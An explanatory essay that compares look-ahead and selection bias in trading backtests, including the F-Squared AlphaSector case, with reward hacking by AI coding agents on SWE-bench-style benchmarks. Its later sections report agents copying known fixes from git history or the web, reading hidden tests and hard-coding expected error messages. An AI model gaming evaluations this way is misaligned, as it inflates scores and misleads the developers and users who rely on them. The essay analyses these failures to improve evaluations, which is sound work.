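# What trading backtests teach about AI systems that exploit flawed simulators

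## Backtests, simulators and the bias of searching them

A backtest is a simulation of how a trading strategy would have performed on past market data. Banks, hedge funds and private traders use backtests to choose among strategies before risking money, because real results take years and a computer can replay ten years of prices in seconds. Developers of AI systems similarly train and score robots in physics engines and coding agents in copies of software projects, where attempts use few resources and mistakes do little harm.

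Any such stand-in for the real setting is a simulator, and every simulator has errors. These become a problem in a search, which means trying many candidates and keeping those that score best. Good candidates score well, but so do candidates that benefit from the simulator's errors. Traders have dealt with this for decades, and their experience bears on AI systems that get high scores without doing the intended task.

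### How a backtest works

A backtest needs past data, such as the daily closing prices of one share over ten years, and a trading rule precise enough for a program to follow. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) used a deliberately simple rule. On a fixed business day of each month, the program puts all available funds into the share, then sells after a set number of days, or earlier if the loss reaches a set percentage. A second version bets on a fall in the price instead of a rise.

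The program then steps through the prices day by day. Whenever the rule calls for a trade, the program creates a simulated order and applies a fill model, which determines whether the order goes through and at what price. The crudest fill model executes every order in full at the closing price and charges nothing for it. At the end, the program condenses the resulting series of gains and losses into a score.

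The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, which bears the name of the economist William Sharpe:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of returns

The risk-free rate is what a safe investment such as short-term government debt pays. The standard deviation, which traders call volatility, measures how widely returns swing around their average. If safe debt pays 3% a year, a strategy that returns 9% a year on average with a standard deviation of 12% has a Sharpe ratio of (9 − 3)/12 = 0.5. A second strategy that returns 7% on average with a standard deviation of 5% has a ratio of (7 − 3)/5 = 0.8, so it does better for the risk it takes, despite its lower return.

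The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, distinguishes between a Sharpe ratio computed from expected returns and a historical one computed from actual returns. Traders want to know the expected ratio, but a backtest gives them a historical one. The expected ratio is hard to estimate from past data because history ran only once and can't be repeated under controlled conditions like a physics experiment. *The Dangers of Backtesting*, part of an online finance textbook, concludes that a backtest "is not an experiment, and it does not prove anything," and that its more modest use is to weed out bad strategies.

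### Reinforcement learning environments and agent sandboxes

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. According to the research group Epoch AI, developers training a language model this way give it a task and a set of actions, such as running code. A grader, typically automatic, scores each attempt, and training uses the scores to make successful approaches more likely. The environment corresponds to the market data and fill model in a backtest, the grader to the Sharpe ratio, and training to the search.

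An agent sandbox is a closed-off computer in which an AI agent can run commands and edit files. Software called a harness runs the agent on its task, controls what it can reach and scores the result. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual way to build a coding task. The builders pick a bug that programmers have already fixed in a public software project and restore the project to its state before the fix. The agent gets a description of the bug and works on the old version. The harness then scores its work with hidden tests that fail on the old version and pass once the fix is applied. As in a backtest, the agent works from a past date, and its score is meaningful only if it can't access later information.

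One large difference is that recorded prices do not react to a simulated order, while an agent's environment changes with every action it takes. A trading rule can exploit only errors already in the data or the fill model, but a coding agent may be able to delete the tests or make the program exit early with a success signal.

The reliability of a grade also depends on what the grader checks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separates the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the test database. Checking the database is a better test than trusting the agent's report. However, the database is still part of the simulator, so a reservation in it does not show that the agent could book a real flight.

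AI researchers use the term reward hacking when a system earns high reward without completing the intended task. Skalse and colleagues (2022), cited in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), formally define a reward as hackable if optimizing it can lower the true reward, the one the designer had in mind. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising behavior by AI systems and sorts the failures by source. In some, the system did what a badly chosen reward literally specified. In others, it broke constraints that the developers believed the training environment enforced.

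Simulator exploitation means gaining score from a flaw in the simulator, so that the gain disappears in the real setting. A robot that walks well only because its physics engine miscalculates friction is exploiting its simulator, and it falls over on a real floor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of a different problem, in which a drone earns reward for covering users with a signal and hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low. The designer left the battery out of the reward, so the drone would earn the same reward over a real city, and a perfect simulator would not help. Many published figures for reward hacking mix such mechanisms, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, advises against pooling them into a single rate.

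### Why the best score is too high

A search overstates its winner even if the simulator is right on average about every candidate. The argument takes only a few lines. Let μᵢ be the true value of candidate i, which nobody observes, and let Vᵢ be its score in the simulator. Assume that each score is correct on average, so that E[Vᵢ] = μᵢ, where E stands for the average over many repetitions with fresh data. In any one repetition, the highest score is at least as high as the score of any particular candidate j:

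max(V₁, …, Vₙ) ≥ Vⱼ

Taking averages on both sides preserves the inequality, so E[max(V₁, …, Vₙ)] ≥ E[Vⱼ]. This is true for every j, including the candidate with the highest average. Therefore

E[max(V₁, …, Vₙ)] ≥ max(E[V₁], …, E[Vₙ])

If we take the best score in each repetition and average those scores, the result is at least as high as the highest average score of any single candidate. The two are equal only if one candidate has the best score, or ties for it, in every repetition.

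The right-hand side is the true value of the best candidate available. The search may have picked a different one, whose true value can be lower but not higher. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, therefore distinguishes two gaps: how far the top estimate lies above the value of the truly best option, and how far it lies above the true value of the chosen option. An investor who has bought the winning strategy faces the second gap, which on average is at least as large as the first.

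The effect appears with just two strategies. Suppose each has a true value of 0, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the other. Four cases are equally likely: both strategies look good, only the first does, only the second does, or both look bad. The higher estimate is +1 in the first three cases and −1 in the last, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the estimate for whichever strategy looks better is 0.5 too high on average.

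The size of the bias depends on how the errors are correlated. The winner's average score is 0, with no bias, if both estimates always err in the same direction, and +1 if they always err in opposite directions. A thousand variants of one trading rule share most of their trades, and hence much of their luck, so they inflate the best score less than a thousand unrelated rules would.

The example follows one in *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which gave the effect its name. Smith and Winkler showed that analysts who always choose the project with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures for equally good candidates with independent, normally distributed errors, where the expected disappointment rises from 0.56 standard deviations with two candidates to 1.54 with ten.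 The expected disappointment is smaller when one candidate is clearly better, because luck then seldom decides which one is chosen. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) states the same inequality for robot simulators and calls the excess the "simulation optimization bias".

### Chance errors and fixed flaws

The derivation assumed scores that are right on average, and few simulators meet that standard. It helps to split a score into three parts:

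Vᵢ = μᵢ + bᵢ + εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the chance error from the particular days or test questions in the data, and it averages out over fresh data. The term bᵢ is an error in the simulator that recurs on every run. If a strategy would pay 5% a year in trading costs and the fill model leaves them out, its return is 5 percentage points too high in every year tested. A search favors candidates with a high sum of μᵢ, bᵢ and εᵢ. When the researcher scores the winner again on fresh data from the same simulator, a new εᵢ that averages zero replaces the lucky one. The score then tends to fall toward μᵢ + bᵢ, which still includes the full simulator error.

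This works only on new data. Repeating a backtest on the same ten years gives the same result, including whatever part of it was due to luck.

Bailey and colleagues isolated the effect of chance by generating random prices, on which no rule can have any skill. They had a program try every combination of entry day, holding period, loss limit and direction. In half of their 400 runs, there were 55,000 combinations. The winning rules had Sharpe ratios centered on 0.9 in-sample (on the data used to select them). Their average Sharpe ratio was zero out-of-sample (on fresh random prices).

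An out-of-sample test becomes less reliable the more it is used. A researcher who looks at the result, adjusts the strategy and tests again is now using both sets of data to search for a strategy. Bailey and colleagues warn that with enough tries, one can find a strategy that does well on both sets but has no skill.

Larger samples also reduce this bias. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 selection questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 questions never used for selection. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

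More data does not correct a fixed flaw in a simulator. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove this in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* with a small construction in which a statistical model serves as the simulator. In a numerical version, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at a dose of 0.99, and then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst has unlimited, noise-free data on all doses and fits a straight line through the origin. The line fits very well, with a typical error of about 6 points, but it cannot represent the drop. An optimizer using it therefore picks a dose of 1, which lies in the small range where the line is badly wrong, with a predicted benefit of 99.5 and a true benefit of 0. Splitting the data and fitting a second line as an independent check does not reveal the error, because the second line is identical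 to the first.

The same researchers tried a realistic case, an algorithm that assigns refugees to cities so that more of them find work. They built artificial data in which no assignment could beat a random one. A published evaluation method still reported employment gains of around 60%, and a variant that resampled the data also reported large, stable gains. Some of the reported gain may be ordinary luck that the algorithm picked up, so this case is less pure than the straight line. The test doesn't settle whether the gains that earlier studies reported for real refugees are false, but it does show that stability under resampling, which reassures many analysts, is weak evidence that a gain is real.

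Selection can produce a false score without any intent to cheat. The program that Bailey and colleagues wrote looped through days of the month and kept the highest number, with no concept of a market or of cheating. Analysts who discard their poor strategies and keep the good ones introduce the same bias, "unwittingly" in the paper's word. Reinforcement learning likewise strengthens whatever earned reward, whether that was a real solution or a trick. An agent that can read the grader's code might find a flaw in one attempt where blind search needs thousands, but a false score alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

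### Four classic biases

Traders have names for the errors that most often spoil a backtest. *The Seven Sins of Quantitative Investing*, from the same online textbook, takes its list from a 2014 study by analysts at Deutsche Bank. Four of the entries matter most for a comparison with AI:

- Look-ahead bias: the simulation uses information that was not available when the decision had to be made.
- Survivorship bias: the data leave out the cases that failed, such as companies that went bankrupt.
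- Selection bias: the best score among many trials (a trial is one candidate scored during a search) owes part of its height to luck.
- Unrealistic execution: the fill model completes orders at prices, sizes or costs that no trader could get in the market.

Selection bias comes from chance, while the other three biases are normally constant flaws. A database that omits bankrupt companies omits them in every period, so another ten years of data from the same source will have the same distortion. Language models have added a new form of look-ahead bias. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) gives the example of a model that trades in a simulated 2018 while its weights, the numbers set during training, contain knowledge of economic events after 2020. Moving the test to 2016 or 2017 would not help, because the model's training data also cover what followed those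 years.

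## Look-ahead bias: the AlphaSector track record

In autumn 2008 F-Squared Investments, a firm in Wellesley, Massachusetts, launched a strategy called AlphaSector. It moved money in and out of nine exchange-traded funds (ETFs), funds that trade like shares, each holding companies from one industry. By June 2014 about $28.5 billion followed the strategy. *In the Matter of F-Squared Investments, Inc* (2014), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, set out what was wrong with AlphaSector's track record.

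The advertised record ran from April 2001 to September 2008 and beat the S&P 500 by a wide margin. F-Squared told investors that it came from real accounts. According to Fortune (2014), the firm claimed in a press release that clients had had $100 million in the strategy since 2001, when in fact they had no money in it. F-Squared had calculated the whole record in 2008, using signals from another adviser's college intern, who had been 14 years old in 2001. The false claim about real accounts was separate from the look-ahead bias, which would have inflated the record even if F-Squared had labeled it a backtest.

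### A one-week shift

AlphaSector owned an ETF when its weekly signal was positive and stayed out otherwise. For nearly all of the period, the signal came from a moving average, the mean of the last 41 or 61 weekly closing prices. It was positive if the average had risen since the week before. Moving the average forward by a week adds the newest price and drops the oldest, so for the 41-week version

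Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁ = (Pₜ − Pₜ₋₄₁) / 41

where Pₜ is the closing price in week t and Aₜ is the average. The signal is therefore positive exactly when the latest close is higher than the close 41 weeks earlier. Nobody can know this until week t is over, so the first week in which a portfolio can act on the signal is week t + 1.

The analyst who built the record applied each signal to the same week whose closing price produced it. Suppose an ETF closed at 98 last week and 103 this week, and the close 41 weeks before each was 100. The signal turns positive at 103, and a real investor would buy at about that price. The backtest recorded a purchase at 98, so its returns included the 5% rise that had triggered the signal. When a fall in price turned a signal negative, the backtest recorded the sale before the fall. The error changes the results only in weeks when a signal changes, but in those weeks it tends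 to raise the backtested return.

The SEC's order gives the results for $100,000 invested on April 1, 2001. The yearly rates below follow from its dollar figures.

| Investment | Value on August 24, 2008 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | $128,000 | 28% | 3.4% |
| AlphaSector, signals applied on time | $138,000 | 38% | 4.4% |
| AlphaSector, as advertised | $235,000 | 135% | 12.2% |

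The SEC put the inflation at "approximately 350%", the ratio of the advertised gain to the correct one (135/38 ≈ 3.55). Strictly, the advertised gain was 255% larger, and the final account value was 70% higher. The advertised account beat the index by $107,000, and $97,000 of that came from the shift.

This was a fixed flaw, so a backtest on another seven years of prices would have seemed to confirm the strategy.

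### Warnings that changed nothing

The analyst realized the mistake by late September 2008, shortly after the advertising began, and alerted Howard Present, F-Squared's co-founder and chief executive. The firm kept advertising the record for five more years. In 2012 an outside lawyer who ran a mock audit recommended that the firm make sure it had documents supporting the early years. That October, Present received a copy of an old email about how the supplier dated its signals, which should have made him question the timing. In July 2013 the supplier told him it could not reproduce the record. F-Squared took the record off its website that September.

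In December 2014 F-Squared admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $35 million: $30 million in gains and a $5 million penalty. In announcing the settlement, the SEC (2014) described the analyst's original mistake as inadvertent. Present went to trial. An employee testified that he had found the error and told Present about it, and the jury found that Present had acted at least recklessly (Judge Sorokin, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Present*, 2018). The final judgment required him to pay over $13 million (SEC, *Court Orders Former F-Squared CEO to Pay Over $13 Million*, 2018).

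Virtus Investment Advisers, a larger firm, hired F-Squared in 2009 to help run some of its mutual funds and used the record to sell them. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Virtus Investment Advisers, Inc* (2015) describes several chances Virtus missed to check the record. Virtus doubted the "live" record at the outset but never checked whether anyone had traded on the signals. In autumn 2009 FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, warned Virtus that the record was backtested and that someone could manipulate a backtest to get the results they wanted. In May 2013 the signal supplier also told Virtus that it had tried to recreate the record and failed, but Virtus did not follow up. Its AlphaSector funds had meanwhile grown from $191 million to about $11.5 billion.

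Virtus paid $16.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's enforcement director said in *Mutual Fund Adviser Advertised False Performance Claims* (2015) that Virtus had accepted the numbers "at face value". In 2016 the SEC penalized 13 more advisory firms that had repeated F-Squared's claims, according to *Investment Advisers Paying Penalties for Advertising False Performance Claims* (2016). The only check in this story that directly tested the arithmetic was the supplier's attempt to rebuild the record from its own signals, which came almost five years after the launch.

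### A clerical error with no search behind it

It is fair to object that this began with a clerical error, when an analyst misdated some signals, and not with a program that tried thousands of variants until one hit on the leak. F-Squared did test several sets of portfolio rules before choosing one, but with correct timing the chosen rules earned only $10,000 more than the index, so that search explains little of the result.

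But review also selects which errors remain. A researcher has more reason to look for a bug when a backtest loses money than when it does well. Suppose a firm's analysts make 100 timing errors, half of which raise the result and half of which lower it. If review catches 80% of the errors that lower the result and 20% of those that raise it, 10 of the first kind and 40 of the second remain. Four in five of the remaining errors then make the strategy look better than it is, even though the original errors were balanced and nobody intended this. In the notation of the previous section, uneven review selects for a high bᵢ, the simulator's recurring error.

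F-Squared fits this pattern imperfectly, because its analyst found the error within weeks. The selection happened afterward, when the firm kept the better result. If the shift had instead pushed the result below the index, F-Squared would have had a strong reason to correct it before advertising.

A real search makes a leak more dangerous, and *When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how much. The experiment started with a clean backtest and switched on one leak at a time, keeping the data, trading costs and portfolio rules the same. In the clean version, a model made its forecasts after the market closed and bought at the next morning's opening price. One leak let the model use a full day's prices and trading volume and still buy at that day's opening price.

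On US shares with five-day forecasts, this leak raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.49 to 5.90 for a fixed rule that buys the shares that have recently risen most. The fixed rule gained by accident, much as AlphaSector did. The ratio rose from 0.68 to 22.33 for a linear model fitted to past data, and from 0.57 to 23.40 for a model built from decision trees. Fitting searches over a model's internal settings and gives weight to any inputs that predict the outcome, including leaked ones. The ratios of two neural networks designed for sequences rose by only about 4 and 6, so fitted models do not always gain more from a leak than a fixed rule does.

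Other leaks had little effect. Models usually need their inputs rescaled to a common range, and using the whole sample to set that range lets in some information from the future. Zhang and colleagues found that this changed the Sharpe ratio by less than 0.4 in every case, on both US and Chinese shares. To know how inflated a backtest's result is, researchers therefore need to measure the effect of each leak, not just list them.

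### Subtler leaks and their remedies

F-Squared's error was easy to describe once someone had noticed it. Other look-ahead errors are already in the data before an analyst begins. A company may report its annual profit in March and correct the figure in November. If a database overwrites the original figure with the correction, a backtest that picks shares in April will use a number that nobody had until November.

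*Sample-Dependent Results Using Accounting and Market Data* (Banz and Breen, 1986), an early study of the problem, compared Compustat, a standard database of company accounts, with a data set free of look-ahead bias and of the bias from selecting companies after the fact. Banz and Breen picked portfolios using the same kind of accounting data from each source and got significantly different returns, which led to different conclusions about the hypothesis they were testing. Because the second data set removed both biases together, the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to look-ahead.

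The remedy is a point-in-time database, which keeps every version of a figure along with the date it became available. If a backtest needs a company's profit as of April, the database returns the version that existed in April. A cheaper remedy is a reporting lag. According to CXO Advisory, an investment research site, a 2016 paper by Juhani Linnainmaa and Michael Roberts treats accounts as unavailable until six months after a company's fiscal year ends. A lag deals with late publication, but it can't recover an original figure that a database has overwritten.

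Lists of companies can also leak information about the future. *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Daniel, Sornette and Wohrmann, 2008) simulated an investor who in January 2001 put equal amounts into the 500 companies that would make up the S&P 500 at the end of 2006. This portfolio returned 6.4% a year and comfortably beat the index. The index adds companies that have grown large, so the 2006 list reveals which companies did well in the years before. Some of the advantage came from holding equal amounts, since the index gives larger companies more weight. The remedy is again a dated record, in this case of which companies were in the index on each day.

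Machine learning adds a leak through overlapping labels. A label is the outcome a model learns to predict, such as a share's return over the next 20 days. Suppose a researcher tests a model on days 501 to 600 and trains it on the days before and after. The label for day 490 depends on prices up to day 510, so a model trained on it has learned from prices inside the test period. Marcos López de Prado, a quantitative investor, proposed two corrections in 2017. Purging removes training examples that overlap in time with the test labels, here days 481 to 500 and 601 to 620. An embargo removes a further stretch after the test period, for instance 50 observations out of 1,000, because later data may still reflect events that markets take time to absorb.

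F-Squared's error was in the timing of its simulated trades. The safeguard against this is an execution lag, a rule that a simulated trade happens only after its signal exists, as in the clean backtest of Zhang and colleagues. A one-week lag would have reduced AlphaSector's $235,000 to $138,000. Purging and embargo would not have caught the error because they control which examples a model learns from.

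### Changing the future to test the past

Each of these remedies closes one kind of leak. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) proposes a single property that covers them all. The property relies on distinguishing a figure's reference time, the period it describes, from its availability, the time when someone could first have known it. A profit figure for 2005 that came out in March 2006 has a reference time of 2005, but a backtest may use it only from March 2006. For a coding agent working on an old version of a project, the project's later history is also future data.

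A backtest is free of look-ahead if changing data that became available after a decision can never change that decision. Let I and I′ be two versions of the input data, and let dₜ be the decision at time t. Then for every t,

if I and I′ agree on everything available by time t, then dₜ(I) = dₜ(I′).

The idea comes from computer security, where a program satisfies non-interference if its public outputs do not depend on its secret inputs. Here, future data takes the place of the secret inputs.

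One can test for look-ahead bias by altering the later data, running the backtest again and checking whether any earlier decision changes. For F-Squared, one could raise an ETF's closing price in a single week. A correct backtest might hold something different from the following week on, while F-Squared's could hold something different during the week that ended with that price. Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on one of their models. Altering future prices changed the forecasts of a version whose inputs averaged over later days, but not those of the clean version.

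Such a test can prove that a leak exists but not that there is none, since a leak may show up only on dates or for changes that nobody tried. Fonseca therefore built a checker that examines the backtest's steps without running them. It assigns each input the time it became available, and it assigns each calculated value the latest time among its inputs, even if the value is relabeled with an earlier date. The checker accepts a decision at time t only if everything that feeds into it was available by t.

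Fonseca compared the two approaches on 53 small backtests, 33 of which had leaks. The checker caught all 33, while the test that alters future data missed 18. But the checker also wrongly rejected 15 of the 20 clean backtests, and the other method rejected none. Some false alarms came from subtracting a future value from itself. The result is always zero and reveals nothing, but the checker looks only at which data enter a calculation, not at what is done with them. The backtests were designed to be difficult, so these rates do not indicate how either method would do on ordinary ones.

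Fonseca proves that no checker can determine whether every backtest leaks future data if the time when a figure becomes available can depend on the values of other data. Such a backtest could simulate an arbitrary computer program and release a future price only if the program stops. Determining whether the backtest leaks would then require determining whether the program ever stops, which is impossible in general. Fonseca's checker avoids this problem by requiring that availability follow from publication dates and schedules, as it normally does in practice.

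The checker also can't detect knowledge of later events in a language model, and it doesn't verify the dates on its inputs. The second limit matters for AlphaSector because F-Squared received finished signals from a supplier. If it had entered them with dates one week too early, the checker would have accepted the backtest. If F-Squared's program had instead computed the moving averages from prices, the checker would have rejected it, because each week's holdings depended on that week's closing price.

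## Coding agents that look up the known fix

AlphaSector's backtest used closing prices a week before anyone could have known them. Coding benchmarks built from old bugs can also expose later information, because the fix for each bug already exists, usually in public. An agent that finds the fix can copy it and pass the tests without working out what was wrong.

### Tasks made from old bugs

SWE-bench, the model for later coding benchmarks, takes its tasks from open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI, it grades an agent's code with tests that fail until the problem is fixed and with tests that passed before the change and must still pass after it. The second kind keeps an agent from repairing one function by breaking another.

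Later benchmarks use the same method. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that software developers checked for clarity and fairness, and SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks, many of which require changes to several files.

The method yields realistic tasks with a ready-made grader, but each task is a past problem that someone has already solved. The solution may be in the project's saved history, on the public web or in the model's memory from training. Builders can block access to the history and the web during a test, but not to the model's memory.

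### The leak through repository history

Most software projects use Git, a program that saves a snapshot of the code, called a commit, with each change. To set up a task, the builders copy the whole project and restore its files to the commit before the fix. Git keeps the later commits, so unless the builders delete them, the sandbox still contains the fix and a description of what it does.

The leak became public in 2025, when Jacob Kahn of Meta described it in SWE-bench's list of bug reports. The maintainers had already written code to hide later history, but it missed some. After his report, they removed the future commits from the benchmark's sandboxes and did a further cleanup in early 2026, according to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026), a study published by Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool. The repair gives the agent the project as it stood on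 a past date, much as a point-in-time database does for company accounts. It did not change the copies that other organizations, including Cursor, had already downloaded.

Successful lookups seemed rare at first. In late 2025 the US standards agency NIST searched its own test logs for what it calls "solution contamination", where an agent solves a task using information it would not have in the realistic setting. In the logs for 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it found two that OpenAI's o3 had solved after reading a newer version of the code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 opened some future commits, but never the one with the fix it needed.

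SWE-bench Pro had the same leak. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites public reports of it from 2025 and 2026. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which was increasingly contaminated. Developers who followed this advice moved to a benchmark whose standard sandboxes still contained the fixes.

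### Cursor's audit

Jain examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, with the model at "max", its highest effort setting. A language model read the problem statement and full record of each run and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known answer. It did not see whether the run had passed, so a good score could not influence its verdict.

In 57% of the runs, the agent found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the repository history for the later commit and took the fix from there. Of the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

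One task used a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program, but the sandbox also had a newer, working copy of jq installed. When the agent tried to reproduce the bug with that copy, the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed it and searched for the fix. Another agent found a web page that displayed the benchmark's hidden tests and fixes. A third obtained hidden tests and wrote the expected error message directly into its code.

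Jain then built a stricter harness. Before the agent starts, the harness replaces the project's history with a single commit containing the old code, and restores the original history only for scoring. It also blocks internet access, except to approved sites for installing software packages. The agent could still find some answers through those sites, since NIST had caught o3 installing a newer version of a package to read the corrected code.

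On SWE-bench Pro, the score of Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The drops on SWE-bench Multilingual were smaller:

| Model (effort setting) | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
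| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

The leak also changed the ranking. Composer 2.5 was level with GPT-5.4 in the standard harness and 3.6 points behind it in the strict one.

Opus 4.8 looked up far more fixes than it needed. If 63% of its passes on SWE-bench Pro followed a lookup, those passes made up about 55 points of its 87.1% score, yet the score fell by only 14 points without lookups. Assuming it kept its other passes, it solved about three quarters of the looked-up tasks again without help. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern by counting tasks directly. A leading model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed, and it still passed 237 of them after they blocked GitHub. The share of runs with a lookup is therefore a poor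 measure of how inflated a score is.

Part of the drop may also come from faulty tasks. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 141 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, mainly because the hidden tests required something the instructions never stated. In one task, an agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. Agents that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample". An agent that hasn't seen the original fix has to guess which form the test accepts. Competent work can therefore fail such tasks where a lookup would pass, so the strict score may understate what a model can do.

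### Why the models differ

Jain concludes that lookups are far more common in newer, more sophisticated models. The Claude results on SWE-bench Multilingual fit this, since the drop at maximum effort grew from 0.3 points for Opus 4.6 to 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. The GPT models show no such rise, and Jain doesn't explain why. With 300 tasks and a pass rate of 80%, a single run has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the small differences among the GPT models could be chance. The increase across the three Claude models is harder to explain by chance.

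Ability may explain part of the difference, since a stronger agent is better at recognizing an old public bug and finding the fix. It can't explain all of it, because GPT models also became stronger. *Coding or Cheating?* argues instead that models learn during training to search for fixes. If the training environments leak fixes, searching for them earns reward, and the habit persists. The study gave models 20 difficult tasks in a sandbox with no fixes and no internet access. All eight models in the main comparison still searched for answers on some tasks, mostly the harder ones. A learned habit would explain this, but so would a guess that a fix might be nearby. Telling the two apart would require evidence from the training runs.

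The same study tested Opus 4.8 as a baseline and found essentially no attempts to look up the fix. The only flagged action was a check of installed packages, a normal step for the build problem in that task. Yet Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in most of Cursor's runs. The two setups differed, since the closed sandbox let agents read and plan but not edit, and each team used its own harness and prompts. Jain also notes that lookup attempts became more frequent when the prompt told the model to work without stopping. A lookup rate therefore describes a model together with its prompt and harness.

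Other measurements do not show a steady rise from one Claude model to the next. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, judged both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to have cheated in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed. In a conference talk summarized by AI Engineer, Datacurve put the rate of attempts to recover fixes from the history at 25% for Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Google's Gemini models and zero for GPT models. It did not say how many runs each figure was based on.

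Opus 4.6 may have searched the history often but gained little from it, which would reconcile Datacurve's figures with Cursor's small drop. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), also suggests that the model gained little. Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% with the history hidden and GitHub blocked, compared with the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different agent software, but it gives no sign that the model depended on lookups.

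The later Opus 5 seems to look up fixes less often. Dan and colleagues removed the future commits but left the network open, and only 32 of Opus 5's 642 runs contacted a code-hosting site. Their tasks also had clearer instructions than Cursor's, which may have made the model less likely to search.

NIST found that GPT-5 and o3 sometimes solved challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking problems from past competitions, by finding a published solution online. It found no such cases among the Claude models it tested.

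### Did the strict harness also remove legitimate help?

Blocking the internet also takes away documentation and discussions of similar problems, so a lower score might partly reflect the loss of ordinary tools. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested this by running three models on SWE-bench Multilingual with and without internet access. In half of the runs, they told the agent to write its own solution and not to look up the existing one. They had removed the future commits in every run.

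| Model | Internet, standard prompt | No internet, standard prompt | Internet, lookups forbidden | No internet, lookups forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 79.0% |

Under the standard prompt, internet access added between 9 and 13 points. When the prompt forbade lookups, access added 0.3 points for two models and slightly lowered the third's score. This suggests that nearly all of the benefit came from looking up the known fix. However, the instruction confined agents to the project they were given, so it may also have discouraged them from reading documentation.

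DeepSWE offers a second check because its tasks are original. Internet access added 1.5 to 4.4 points on these tasks under the standard prompt, and some of that gain still came from finding existing code. So legitimate help from the web seems to add a few points at most, much less than the 9 to 13 points gained on the older bugs.

Cursor's strict harness also hid commits made before the bug report, which programmers read to learn why the code is written as it is. A cleaner experiment would remove only information from after the report, just as a test for look-ahead bias changes only future prices. SWE-bench's own repair does this for the commit history. Opus 4.6 did almost as well in the strict harness, so it can't have relied much on older commits or documentation, but a newer model might make better use of them.

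Cursor also had a commercial interest in the result. It competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But the study reported its largest drop on SWE-bench Pro for Cursor's own model. Outside evidence also supports a sizable effect. Dan and colleagues describe a separate repair of SWE-bench Pro in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes, a net loss of 171 of the 731 tasks, or 23 percentage points.

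### When looking up a fix is part of the job

Programmers often check whether someone has already fixed a bug, and applying a published fix is usually the right decision. An agent's skill at finding such fixes is useful to users, except when the bug is new. Whether looking up a fix counts as exploiting the simulator depends on what the score is meant to predict. AlphaSector had no such ambiguity, since no investor could ever buy at last week's price.

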